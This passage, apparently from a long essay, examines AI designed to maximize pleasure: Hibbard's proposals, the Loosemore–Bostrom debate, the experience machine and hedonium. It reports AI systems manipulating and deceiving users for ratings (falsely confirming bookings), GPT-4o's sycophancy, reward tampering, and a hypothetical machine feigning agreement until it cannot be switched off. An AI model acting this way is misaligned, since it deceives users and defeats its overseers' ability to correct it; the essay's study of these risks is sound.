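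Even a detector that excluded every fake smiling face would not make the proposal safe. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes a later paper in which Yudkowsky argues that the machine would still fill the galaxy with as many real smiling faces as the available matter allowed. It could also alter existing people so that they never stopped smiling.

Hibbard changed his design several times. In a 2004 version, the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like, and whoever it currently recognizes as human confirms or corrects its judgments. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference from the earlier design, and a machine that can manufacture smiles could presumably also make people agree with it. In 2005 Hibbard replaced immediate pleasure with long-term life satisfaction. He also proposed that the machine count anyone who dies as maximally unhappy from then on,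 so that it would have no reason to kill people it could not make happy.

His 2014 book concedes the main point. Hibbard writes there that the original proposal might lead AI to alter humans "to increase their expressions of happiness." An illustration shows a robot that first earns its reward by helping a man, and then operates on his brain so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. Hibbard's remedy is to change whose judgment counts. Suppose *f* is a possible future and there are *n* people. The vulnerable design scores *f* by the standards people will have once they are living in it:

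(1/n) Σ_d u_d,then(f)

The new one uses the standards they have now:

(1/n) Σ_d u_d,now(f)

Here u_d is the value, between 0 and 1, that person *d* gives to their own life in that future. With the electrodes in, Ana might rate her life at 1. The machine instead shows the scene to a simulation of Ana as she is today, lets her look around, and asks for her rating. If she says 0.1, the machine gains almost nothing from the operation. The operation can still change Ana's later standards, but those don't affect the score.

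This is an improvement, and it requires no explicit rule against brain surgery, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of the simulated Ana. It also ties the future to present people's opinions, so Hibbard generalizes the formula to let the reference date move forward. That could bring back some of the old incentive if the machine has influenced people in the meantime. Pleasure is also no longer the goal, since a future full of it scores badly if people today dislike the prospect.

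### Whether the machine would know better

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks all scenarios of this kind are incoherent. One of his examples comes from an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who imagined a computer that maximizes human pleasure by putting everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore says that if a person seriously proposed this as the way to make everyone happy, we would doubt their sanity. He finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it reaches the same conclusion.

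Loosemore argues that any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its reasoning fallible. Suppose its programmers tell it that the drip plan conflicts violently with their intentions, and so is evidence of a design error. The scenario works only if the machine replies, in effect, "I don't care." Loosemore calls the assumption behind that reply the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no context can make it reconsider. A machine that followed this doctrine while knowing it was fallible would contradict itself, and Loosemore expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

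Bostrom answers that understanding what the programmers meant would not change the machine's goal. It would take their intentions into account only as a means to that goal, perhaps by pretending to share them until nobody could switch it off. Danaher thinks this possibility creates a problem, because if good behavior can always be a pretense, it becomes hard to say what evidence would ever count in a machine's favor.

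If the programmers tell the machine that the drip will cause less pleasure than it predicts, it has good reason to listen, because it might be wrong about a fact that matters to its goal. But if they tell it that they never wanted this kind of pleasure, it can coherently reply that it doesn't care. They may be right, but that gives it no reason to expect a lower score. Similarly, people can accept that sexual desire evolved because it led to children and still use contraception.

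Loosemore has a better point about checking with the programmers. Yudkowsky had considered telling a machine to satisfy its programmers that its code was right, but objected that it might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine instructed to consult its programmers first would rewire their brains before doing so. A machine that really gave priority to consulting them would not. But then the protection comes from a limit the designers placed on the pursuit of pleasure, not from the machine's intelligence.

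Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a more modest argument for a similar hope. Nobody can program a complex goal in full detail, so a superintelligence would have to learn its goal. Learning usually needs a standard, and if that standard is a further goal, then the further goal was already the real one. Petersen proposes that the machine work out what its vague goal amounts to by making it cohere with everything else it believes and wants. It would then have to make sense of its goal over time, treating its future versions as partners in one continuing project. Since software can be copied and modified, no sharp line would separate those versions from its descendants, or its earlier versions from the humans who designed it. The machine would therefore have to include its designers' intentions, and eventually other people's, in what it made coherent.

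Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical in this way at about 30 percent. The step from coherence to deference seems the weakest, because many people know exactly what their parents hoped they would want and coherently want something else. Petersen also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify in advance, which he thinks would still put us in serious trouble. Happiness in the full sense is complex, and a machine would have to learn what it is, but hotspot activity or a count of smiles is much simpler. The argument therefore offers the least reassurance about simple measures like these, which engineers would also find easiest to use.

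### Systems trained on users' approval

Loosemore contrasted machines that reason from explicit goal statements with networks that, like human brains, combine many weak influences. Today's language models are closer to these networks, and they understand ordinary requests well. But developers train them partly on numerical scores, some of which come from people's reactions. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether understanding what people mean keeps a system from exploiting how they react.

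Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The settings included therapy-style conversations, advice about risky actions, help with bookings and political questions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. In the booking task, for instance, a model would claim a reservation had gone through when it had failed.

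The researchers then varied how many users would reward this behavior. Even when only 2 percent were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad examples, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a weakness that nobody pointed out to it. It cannot show how often real people would reward such behavior, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose their weaknesses.

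Soon afterward, a commercial system failed in a milder way. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but standard evaluations looked good and users in small trials seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it.

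Part of the difficulty is that people like flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the answers as better and trusted the model more.

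Approval is different from pleasure. A rating records one person's judgment of one answer, usually made within seconds, and doesn't measure how the next month goes or how anyone else feels. People sometimes approve of criticism that hurts, and a flattered user who loses a friend may end up with less pleasure overall. A system that accurately maximized H would count that loss, so it would have less reason to flatter than GPT-4o did. The chatbots could also act on people only through words. In these cases, as in Bostrom's story, a score that depends on people's reactions can rise when a system manipulates people instead of helping them. A better measure of pleasure would correct the flattery, but it would still give the electrodes their full score.

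## The experience machine and whether pleasure is all that matters

The electrodes deserve their full score only if nothing besides pleasure makes a life go well. In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) gave the best-known argument that something else does. He imagined a device that stimulates a person's brain to give them any experiences they like. They might feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. Customers pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to pick the next two. While inside, they believe that everything is really happening. Anyone may plug in, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

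Nozick expected readers to refuse the machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither kind nor unkind. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that other people made up. Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what was missing. One would first turn the customer into the sort of person they wished to be, and the other would produce in the real world the results they would have achieved. Nozick thought these would still leave something out, because people want to live their lives themselves.

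### From the story to an argument

The story supports an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. Most people would refuse to plug in.
2. They refuse because they value something besides experience.
3. What people value in this way is a guide to what is good for them.
4. So something besides experience is good for people, and hedonism is false.

The experience machine is an objection to hedonism as a claim about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Hedonistic utilitarians rely on this claim when they add up pleasure. Feldman's version of hedonism avoids the objection if it gives less weight to pleasure taken in things that are false.

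Premise 3 is limited to a guide because a stronger claim would be hard to defend. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, considers a version on which anything that nearly all reasonable people value for itself must be good. He rejects it because the fact that people value something does not show that it is valuable. He finds it more plausible to argue that the best explanation of why so many people value reality is that it is good. But anyone who finds a better explanation can resist that conclusion, and most recent work on the experience machine has looked for one.

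Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, thinks Nozick can do without the first two premises. Readers can ask directly whether plugging in would be best for someone. If it would not, and hedonism implies that it would, hedonism is false. On this reading, it doesn't matter if people refuse to plug in out of an irrational fear of wires. But fear or habit could also distort people's judgment about what is best, so the experiments still matter.

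### Whether people would refuse

Most people refuse the experience machine when given Nozick's wording. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter description, and 71 percent of their participants refused, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

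Some of these refusals are weak evidence about the value of reality. About a third of the students who refused in Weijers's test rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 percent thought it would be depressing to come out every two years. Philosophers do not seem to be much better at following the instructions. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr 2018) tested philosophers and non-philosophers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such failures of imagination affected 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the non-philosophers who did. So premise 1 is true, but the high rate of refusal makes premise 2 look better supported than it is.

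### Why they refuse

Status quo bias is an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. If it explains why people stay out of the machine, people already inside should want to stay there. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 with a story that Buscicchi reprints. A Mr. Smith tells you that you have mistakenly spent your whole life in an experience machine. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or "go back to your real life." In one version, he adds that in real life you are in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and only 3 of 24 participants chose reality.

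That result is hard to interpret, because a person can value reality and still prefer to avoid prison. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports a more revealing version, in which the real life was that of a millionaire in Monaco and 50 percent still chose the machine. A hedonist would presumably leave for a life of luxury, and so would someone who values reality, so something else must have kept half of the participants there.

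Status quo bias could be the reason. According to *Experience machine experiments*, a later paper by Weijers, Basil Smith argued instead that people may reasonably want to keep the relationships they already have. This explanation doesn't help Nozick much, because the friends in De Brigard's story are created by a computer program, and a participant who stays for their sake is treating simulated friendship as worth keeping.

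De Brigard's story also replaces one bias with another, since the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove both biases by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently and will not remember choosing. Participants had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society. Of about 80 students, 54.5 percent chose the machine.

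An earlier version of the experiment, from 2011, gives some idea of how much of this change comes from status quo bias. When Boris was offered a permanent place in the machine, 45 of 93 students (48 percent) thought he should take it. When he had already spent half his life there, 75 of 124 (60 percent) did. The 12-point difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The gap between Boris's case and Nozick's is much larger, about 39 points. Status quo bias probably explains some of that gap, and the rest may come from choosing for a stranger and from clearer instructions.

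But the students who chose the machine for Boris need not have been hedonists. His life there would be much more enjoyable, and they may have thought that the extra pleasure outweighed the benefit to him of living in reality. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90 percent) chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

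The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this study as badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland had anticipated the objection. Participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. People who thought the two lives were equally good would also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

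A better objection is that choosing reality in this story means giving up no pleasure. Nobody can be certain that hedonism is true, so even someone who thinks it very likely should choose reality, just in case. That could explain the answers participants ticked, but it fits their written explanations less well, since most who gave one wrote that reality matters in itself. The two Boris studies used different kinds of participants, but together they suggest that most people place some value on reality and that about half would give it up for a much more pleasant life.

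Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a daily pill that would make people's experiences "almost exclusively pleasurable" for the rest of their lives, without harming their health. Buscicchi reports that 53 percent would take the pill, compared with 29 percent who would enter the machine. Status quo bias alone does not easily explain the difference, because both offers would completely change how a person's life feels. People may prefer the pill because it would not cut them off from the real world, or because pills are more familiar than experience machines.

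Buscicchi objects that the pill raises a different question from Nozick's machine, because people who take it go on living in the real world. He is right, but the pill closely resembles an outcome Muehlhauser and Helm imagine, in which an AI adds a pleasant gloss to everything people feel. Nearly half the participants refused the pill, although they would have stayed in contact with reality. Perhaps some wanted their feelings to fit what happens to them, including grief at a funeral.

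### Whether what people value is a guide to what is good for them

Silverstein (*In Defense of Happiness*, 2000) grants that people care about more than their experiences, but denies that this refutes hedonism. He thinks Nozick's argument relies on two meanings of "matters". Saying that something matters to a person can mean that they care about it or that it makes their life better.

To separate the two, Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave them. People want smoking for its own sake, don't enjoy it, and refuse a cure. Smoking matters to them in the first sense, but it doesn't seem to make their lives better. Even a nearly universal desire can therefore be a bad guide to what makes a life better, though the example doesn't show that this is true of the desire for reality, which seems much less like an addiction.

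Silverstein therefore also tries to explain where the desire for reality comes from. As Bramble summarizes it, people's intuitions about well-being tend to reflect their desires, and desires grow stronger when they lead to happiness. Wanting to keep track of reality usually leads to happiness, whereas wanting happiness itself often makes people less happy, so that desire weakens. People end up caring about reality for its own sake, even though the desire took hold only because it led to happiness.

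Roger Crisp, another defender of hedonism, traces people's reluctance to use the machine back to early humans. He suggests that those who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued real accomplishment became better hunters and gained food and status. If so, people would find the machine unappealing even if reality had no value in itself.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments distort people's answers about the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they discuss a comparison between two lives that feel exactly the same, one in reality and one in a machine. The real life contributes something to the world, so people may rate it higher for moral reasons even when asked only which life is better for the person living it.

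Some evidence suggests that people mix these questions up. Buscicchi describes an experiment in which Sven Nyholm gave 182 undergraduates one of two stories about a doctor called Richard. In one, Richard treats the wounded in a Red Cross hospital, and in the other he carries out executions and experiments in a Nazi death camp. Both stories describe his feelings in the same words. Students rated how far they agreed that Richard was happy on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.63 for the hospital story and 3.54 for the camp story.

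Hedonists can add that nobody has experienced a perfect simulation, so intuitions about one are weak evidence. Nozick partly answers this in his later discussion, where he also uses an ordinary case. He says parents would not wish their child a life of great satisfaction based on deceptions the child never discovers, such as a secretly unfaithful partner and friends who only pretend to admire the child's work. People have plenty of experience of being deceived, and they can understand this case without imagining new technology.

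Nozick also thought that people want contact with reality because it is important, and that it would be important even for someone who didn't want it. So a hedonist has to show that this particular desire is mistaken, not just that desires can be mistaken.

Bramble raises three difficulties for Silverstein's and Crisp's explanations. Neither explains how a person's own desire for reality would produce the feeling that reality is good for people in general. Nor do they say which intuitions about well-being would survive the same kind of explanation, since evolution can presumably also explain why pleasure attracts people. Finally, some people seem to have the intuition without the desire. Bramble doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake, but he still finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best.

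The second difficulty seems the most serious. A hedonist might answer that people in pain know directly that it is bad, without needing an evolutionary explanation or an odd case. This is a good reason to trust the intuition that pleasure and pain matter, but it doesn't show that nothing else matters.

Odd cases can also support hedonism. *Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017) describes lives with a great deal of knowledge, friendship and other supposed goods, but no pleasure and a lot of pain. It seems plausible that, with enough pain, no amount of these other goods could raise such a life above a certain level of well-being. Hedonism implies this, because it holds that the other goods add nothing in themselves. Someone who believes in several goods could say that the limit applies only above a certain amount of pain, but then a tiny increase in pain could make an enormous difference to how well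 a life goes, which is hard to believe. They could instead reject the limit, but then enough knowledge and friendship could make a life of unrelieved pain as good as any other.

### Being contented and being happy

Silverstein notes that J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, published a similar thought experiment a year before Nozick. Smart started from Olds and Milner's rats and imagined a man with electrodes in his brain who can give himself intense pleasure whenever he likes. The man is contented, because he enjoys himself and wants nothing else, but many people would hesitate to call him happy.

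Smart's explanation is that "happy" is partly a word of approval. When we call someone happy, we say that they are contented and enjoying themselves, but we also look favorably on the idea of being in that state ourselves. So two people could agree about everything the man feels and still disagree about whether he is happy.

This helps the hedonist, because the hesitation may reflect the speaker's attitude rather than anything missing from the man's life. But it also means that hedonists can't recommend the electrodes just by calling the result happiness, since the word implies approval, which many people don't give. The timing of that approval matters too, because people may dislike the idea before the operation and welcome it afterward. Hibbard tried to handle this by having his machine use people's present standards.

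### When an AI plugs everyone in

Nozick's customers agree to enter the machine and choose from a library of varied experiences. An AI that maximized pleasure would have no reason to ask permission unless asking raised the total. It would also have no reason to keep the library if a single experience were more pleasant than anything in it. People who object to this outcome might be objecting to the lack of consent, the loss of contact with reality or the endless repetition. Other cases separate these complaints:

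| Case | Consent | Contact with reality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI puts sleeping people into Nozick's machine | No | No | Yes |
| An AI adds the pleasure pill to the water supply | No | Yes | Yes |
| A volunteer chooses one endless blissful experience | Yes | No | No |
| An AI gives everyone one endless blissful experience | No | No | No |

The example of the pill in the water supply separates consent from the question of whether the pill benefits people. A person could believe that the pill makes everyone's life better and still think that the AI wronged them by giving it to them secretly. A hedonist about well-being can agree, because hedonism is a view about what is good for people and is compatible with treating consent as a limit on what others may do to them. The complaint therefore counts against coercion and against any theory that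 permits coercion whenever it raises total well-being, including hedonistic act utilitarianism, but not against hedonism itself.

Retellings of Nozick's story can hide this distinction. In one by the philosopher Kieran Setiya, the person in the machine is a "victim" who doesn't know they are in it, so readers may be reacting partly to what someone has done to the victim. In Nozick's version, the customers consent to enter the machine, and most people still think doing so would be a mistake.

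Nozick also suspected that people in the machine would not really choose anything, and he thought that people want to actually choose, not just seem to. If choosing is good for people in itself, losing it counts against hedonism. Bramble replies that a machine could improve the options a person seems to have and leave the choice to them. A pleasure-maximizing AI would leave people the choice only if doing so produced at least as much pleasure as choosing for them.

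The loss of contact with reality counts directly against hedonism. If two lives feel exactly the same but the real one is better for the person living it, something besides pleasure is good for people. The size of the difference depends partly on the machine. Nozick granted that the machine might be less objectionable if everyone floated in the same tank and shared the same illusion. People could then have real friends, though they would be wrong about where they were.

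The argument against building such a system works only if the AI's outcome would be a catastrophe, and this complaint alone does not make it one. The value of contact with reality would also have to outweigh an enormous gain in pleasure, and about half of Weijers's students did not think it did in Boris's case.

People who object to repetition may mean that a single experience would become boring. Hedonists can share this worry, since boredom reduces pleasure, and an AI that measured pleasure accurately would vary the experience or remove people's capacity for boredom. Others may mean that a life of one unchanging pleasure is worse than a varied life even if it never becomes dull. This view does count against hedonism, and a person can hold it without caring about reality. Nozick points out that people also want to understand nature, to love, and to be moved by tragedy. Someone who thought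 that only experiences matter could want all of these and gladly accept Nozick's library of experiences, but refuse the endless bliss.

Nozick also asks readers to compare two lives with the same total happiness, one that grows steadily happier and one that grows steadily less happy. Most people prefer the first, and Nozick thinks they would give up some happiness to have it. The formula for H gives both lives the same score because it only adds up moments. This is mainly an objection to summing, since someone could believe that only happiness matters and still care about the order in which it comes.

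Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, asked about something very close to the AI's outcome. The machine connects every sentient being to a constant, heroin-like high, with no virtual world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 5.3 percent of participants at a Chinese university said this was a good future that people should want to achieve. The encyclopedia cautions that some may have imagined boredom or found the idea disgusting, and that a question about everyone's future invites moral judgments. Because the case combines the loss of reality with repetition, the result cannot show which of them people minded more.

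An AI could avoid two of the complaints by offering people a varied, shared world and letting them decide whether to enter. The main remaining objection would be that they lose contact with reality, which many people might accept in exchange for enough pleasure. But an AI whose sole goal was total pleasure would make this offer only if no other arrangement produced more pleasure.

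## Hedonium: matter arranged to produce the most pleasure

A machine that maximized pleasure would have no reason to keep using human brains once it could build something that produced pleasure more efficiently. The best thing it could build would be hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per joule. According to *Hedonium*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, the word comes from Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2009 papers on machine ethics. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) used it while considering computers that could run a simulated animal nervous system on far less energy than the animal uses. He called the arrangement that would produce the most pain dolorium.

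Utilitronium is a broader term than hedonium. The Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* defines it as fairly uniform matter optimized for whatever a system values, so for a system that values paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. The entry adds that no uniform material would be best for more complex values. Someone who cares about friendship and discovery would not want any single pattern copied across the universe, though a hedonist who cares only about total pleasure might.

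### Why the best design would not be a brain

Suppose a machine can reach a fixed stock of energy, E. (Matter is limited too, but one resource is enough to show the reasoning.) Each possible design *d* turns a joule into h_d units of pleasure minus pain, and the machine spends E_d joules on it. The total is

Σ_d h_d E_d ≤ E × max_d h_d

Total pleasure reaches its maximum only if the machine uses all its energy on the design that produces the most pleasure per joule, or on designs that tie for best. The machine would therefore copy one design everywhere and set aside no energy for ordinary human lives.

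The human brain is very unlikely to be the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure, because evolution selected brains for reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that people get pleasure only sparingly. Food stops being delicious when we are full, and boredom and tolerance wear down our enjoyment of almost anything we repeat. Much of the brain's work also seems to have little effect on how much anyone feels. For example, a great deal of brain tissue processes fine visual detail, yet blind people are just as aware as people with excellent eyesight.

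Shulman and Bostrom also suggest, more speculatively, that engineers could create pleasures more intense than any human can feel. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal improves its chances of reproducing by a comparable amount, so natural selection favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. A designed mind might feel pleasure as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

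Here is an example. Keeping a person alive takes about 100 watts. Suppose that a device could feel as much pleasure as Ana does on 0.02 watts, a figure invented for illustration. The energy that keeps Ana alive would then run

100 / 0.02 = 5,000 devices

and switching from Ana to the devices would multiply the pleasure by 5,000. Her brain uses only about 20 of the 100 watts, so keeping the brain and discarding the body would already give a factor of 5, if the life support used no energy. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes entirely from the invented figure. Shulman and Bostrom use a milder hypothetical case, in which the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1.

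The conclusion holds even if these numbers are far off. If each device felt only a thousandth as much pleasure as Ana, 5,000 of them would still feel five times as much in total. More worryingly, it also holds when there is a great deal of doubt about whether the devices feel anything. A machine that maximizes expected pleasure would prefer the devices as long as it put the chance that they feel as much as Ana above 1 in 5,000. It would have good reason to investigate first. But if it couldn't settle the question, it would go ahead at odds that no sensible person would accept for their own replacement.

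### How big the minds would be

The best design might be much smaller than a human mind or much larger. Suppose that running a mind costs *c* and that its welfare is proportional to c^a, where *a* describes how quickly welfare grows with cost. A budget of E pays for E/c such minds, so total welfare is proportional to

(E/c) × c^a = E × c^(a−1)

The total rises as the minds get smaller if *a* is less than 1, and as they get bigger if *a* is greater than 1. The table compares one large mind with 100 small ones that together use the same resources, with each small mind's welfare set at 1.

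| Welfare of a mind that costs 100 times as much | Total from one large mind | Total from 100 small minds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | Small minds |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Large mind |

If the smallest minds that could feel anything produced the most welfare per unit of resources, the machine would build enormous numbers of them. Shulman and Bostrom note that insects might then already have a greater total capacity for welfare than humanity does. If the largest minds produced the most, the machine would put everything into a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare per unit of resources happened to peak at our scale, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

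Nobody knows the value of *a*, and it may vary with size. Welfare might grow quickly at first and then level off, which would make some middling size the best. But there is no particular reason for that to be human size, unless well-being is defined by reference to human life, which hedonism does not do.

### Pleasure without lives

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pleasure maximizer would probably build nothing like human society inside a computer. People who look forward to a future full of happy digital minds tend to imagine such a society, with friendships, art and long projects. Today the only way to produce pleasure is to improve some creature's life, so more pleasure usually means better lives. That may no longer be true once engineers can produce pleasure directly.

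One of the essay's examples is a man about to propose to his girlfriend. A computer could simulate his state of mind and the experience of hearing her say yes, then run that moment again and again. This would take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship that led to it, and the formula for total pleasure counts every repetition in full.

Letting simulated people know one another may also waste computing power. If 1,000 of them all know one another, each needs a mental model of the other 999, for a total of 999,000 models. If each lived alone, they would need to represent only trees, rocks and other simple things. Even if solitude made each of them a little less happy, the machine might be able to run so many more that total pleasure would rise. It could also design them not to mind being alone.

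The experience that produces pleasure most efficiently might not be human. The essay imagines discovering that the best way to fill the universe with pleasure is to repeatedly simulate the same excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, but its author would not want to do this.

A hedonistic utilitarian who commented on the essay expects something better, because they think the pleasure a mind can feel grows faster than the computing power it uses (the case in which *a* is greater than 1). The best future would then contain growing, interconnected minds with very rich experiences. That relationship favors large minds, but a large mind could still be solitary or repeat one magnificent moment forever.

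Another possible reply is that feeling requires most of what makes up a life. Perhaps nothing can be conscious unless it has beliefs, makes plans and is aware of itself as lasting through time. If so, butterfly loops either could not exist or would feel nothing. The essay answers that someone who says only GDP matters, but would stop caring about it if it stopped tracking welfare, does not really think that only GDP matters. Similarly, it argues, a person who is relieved to learn that pleasure requires a life must care about the life.

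That seems right, but the argument can persuade only people who feel the relief. A hedonist can accept the butterflies, and *Hedonium is AI Alignment*, another online essay, recommends a universe of devices that simulate something like an enlightened monk at peak bliss. A less radical option is to count only pleasure that occurs within a life. The Forum essay grants that this would avoid the problem, but then the life must matter for some reason, and that reason may be a good other than pleasure. The restriction might also exclude the pleasures of simpler animals.

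A person could also accept hedonism about well-being and still reject hedonium. They might think that pleasure matters because it makes somebody's life go better, and that when a moment of bliss has nothing before or after it, there is hardly anyone for it to benefit. They would agree with the hedonist about what is good for Ana but would not want to replace her with 5,000 devices.

### Mild pleasure over a wide area

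The efficiency argument depends on the assumption that each joule used on the best design produces the same amount of pleasure. Trammell (2019) rejects this assumption in *The potatium shockwave*, whose title refers to the usual image of machines spreading outward and converting all the matter they reach. He argues that if better experiences require disproportionately more resources, welfare-maximizing robots would do better to produce mediocre experiences over a wider area than to fully optimize each planet they came to.

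Suppose, again with invented costs, that producing pleasure *p* on a planet costs p² units of energy, and that getting there costs *f*. A budget of E then covers E/(p² + f) planets and yields a total of

E × p / (p² + f)

which is greatest when p = √f. With a budget of 10,000 and travel costs of 1, the best plan is to settle 5,000 planets at a pleasure of 1 each, for a total of 5,000. Raising each planet to 10 would leave enough energy for only 99 of them, and a total of 990. If travel cost 100 instead, a pleasure of 10 would be the best level. Cheap expansion therefore favors mild pleasures.

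However, Trammell adds that if time is limited, expansion brings diminishing returns, because a planet reached shortly before the end has little time to produce enough pleasure to justify the journey. The robots would then usually bring each planet closer to the arrangement that produces the most pleasure.

His assumption about resources is close to Shulman and Bostrom's case in which welfare grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it, applied to planets instead of minds. If welfare grows faster than resource use, concentrating the resources produces more welfare in both cases. Either way, a hedonistic utilitarian wants the greatest sum of pleasure, and the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) points out in a reply to Shulman's post that this might come from a great deal of weak pleasure. It might consist of something like the feeling of sitting in a fairly comfortable chair, repeated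 across galaxies. LessWrong's description of hedonium as a substance in "a constant state of supreme bliss" can therefore mislead.

### Whether a computer could feel it

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitable computer could be conscious. *Which Computations Do I Care About?* retells the best-known argument for this, which comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that behave exactly as the neurons did. The person goes on talking and acting as before, and insists that nothing has changed. It is hard to believe that their feelings vanished when one particular chip was put in, or slowly faded without the person noticing. If the feelings remain, silicon can support them.

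This argument supports the view that a complete electronic copy of a brain would feel. It gives less support to the view that hedonium would, because hedonium is what remains after engineers remove everything unnecessary for pleasure. Nobody knows how much they could remove before the pleasure disappeared.

*Digital Computers Will Remain Unconscious Until They Recruit Physical Fields* takes the opposite view, that ordinary digital computers have at most trivial experiences because consciousness depends on physical fields. If this is true, a machine that understood it would not build hedonium out of computer chips, but it might use living brain tissue instead. The gain over an ordinary human life might be a factor closer to 5 than to 5,000, but a maximizer would pursue any gain.

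The answer also depends on what pleasure is. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude that language agents, which are AI systems that use a language model to plan and act, probably lack pleasure if it is a kind of feeling. But they may have it if pleasure is an attitude toward something, as Feldman thinks. On the second view, producing pleasure might take few resources, and existing software might already contain some.

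### Whether hedonium is anything definite

The tiny minds that Muehlhauser and Helm imagined, with their reward signals at the maximum, might contain no happiness at all. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gave a reason in a 2015 essay on "hedonium's semantic problem". He considered a program with a counter called "My_happiness", fixed at its maximum, which repeats that it has ultimate happiness. Only a label connects the program to happiness rather than suffering, so if English speakers swapped the meanings of the two words, the same program would be reporting ultimate suffering.

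Armstrong thinks a program's symbols refer to something only if they fit the world in the right way. A program with real expectations, for instance, can be surprised and learn from it. If hedonium ran one program identically in every location, the program's expectations would be either always right or always wrong, and Armstrong doubts that they would still be expectations. He argues that anything clearly happy would have to be much larger than people assume, and would need to explore and interact with its surroundings. Hedonium that met these conditions would resemble a population of extremely happy agents, and Armstrong says he would probably not object to it.

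Readers of the essay replied that this confuses understanding with feeling. An animal that understands very little might be as happy as a person. If the machine filled the universe with human brains on electrodes, those brains would presumably feel large amounts of real pleasure, with hardly anything else in their lives.

Armstrong's argument seems decisive against the counter, whose only connection to pleasure is its label. It is much weaker against brain tissue, or a faithful simulation of it, because Berridge's hedonic hotspots are connected to pleasure whatever anyone calls them. But if pleasure is a gloss that hotspots add to other sensations, the smallest unit of hedonium may need a sensation as well as a hotspot, though it might not need a memory or a plan.

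### Pleasure-like states in language models

In 2026 several groups looked for states like pleasure in existing AI models. Most set aside whether the models feel anything and asked about "functional" pleasure and pain, meaning internal states that affect a model's behavior as pleasure and pain affect ours.

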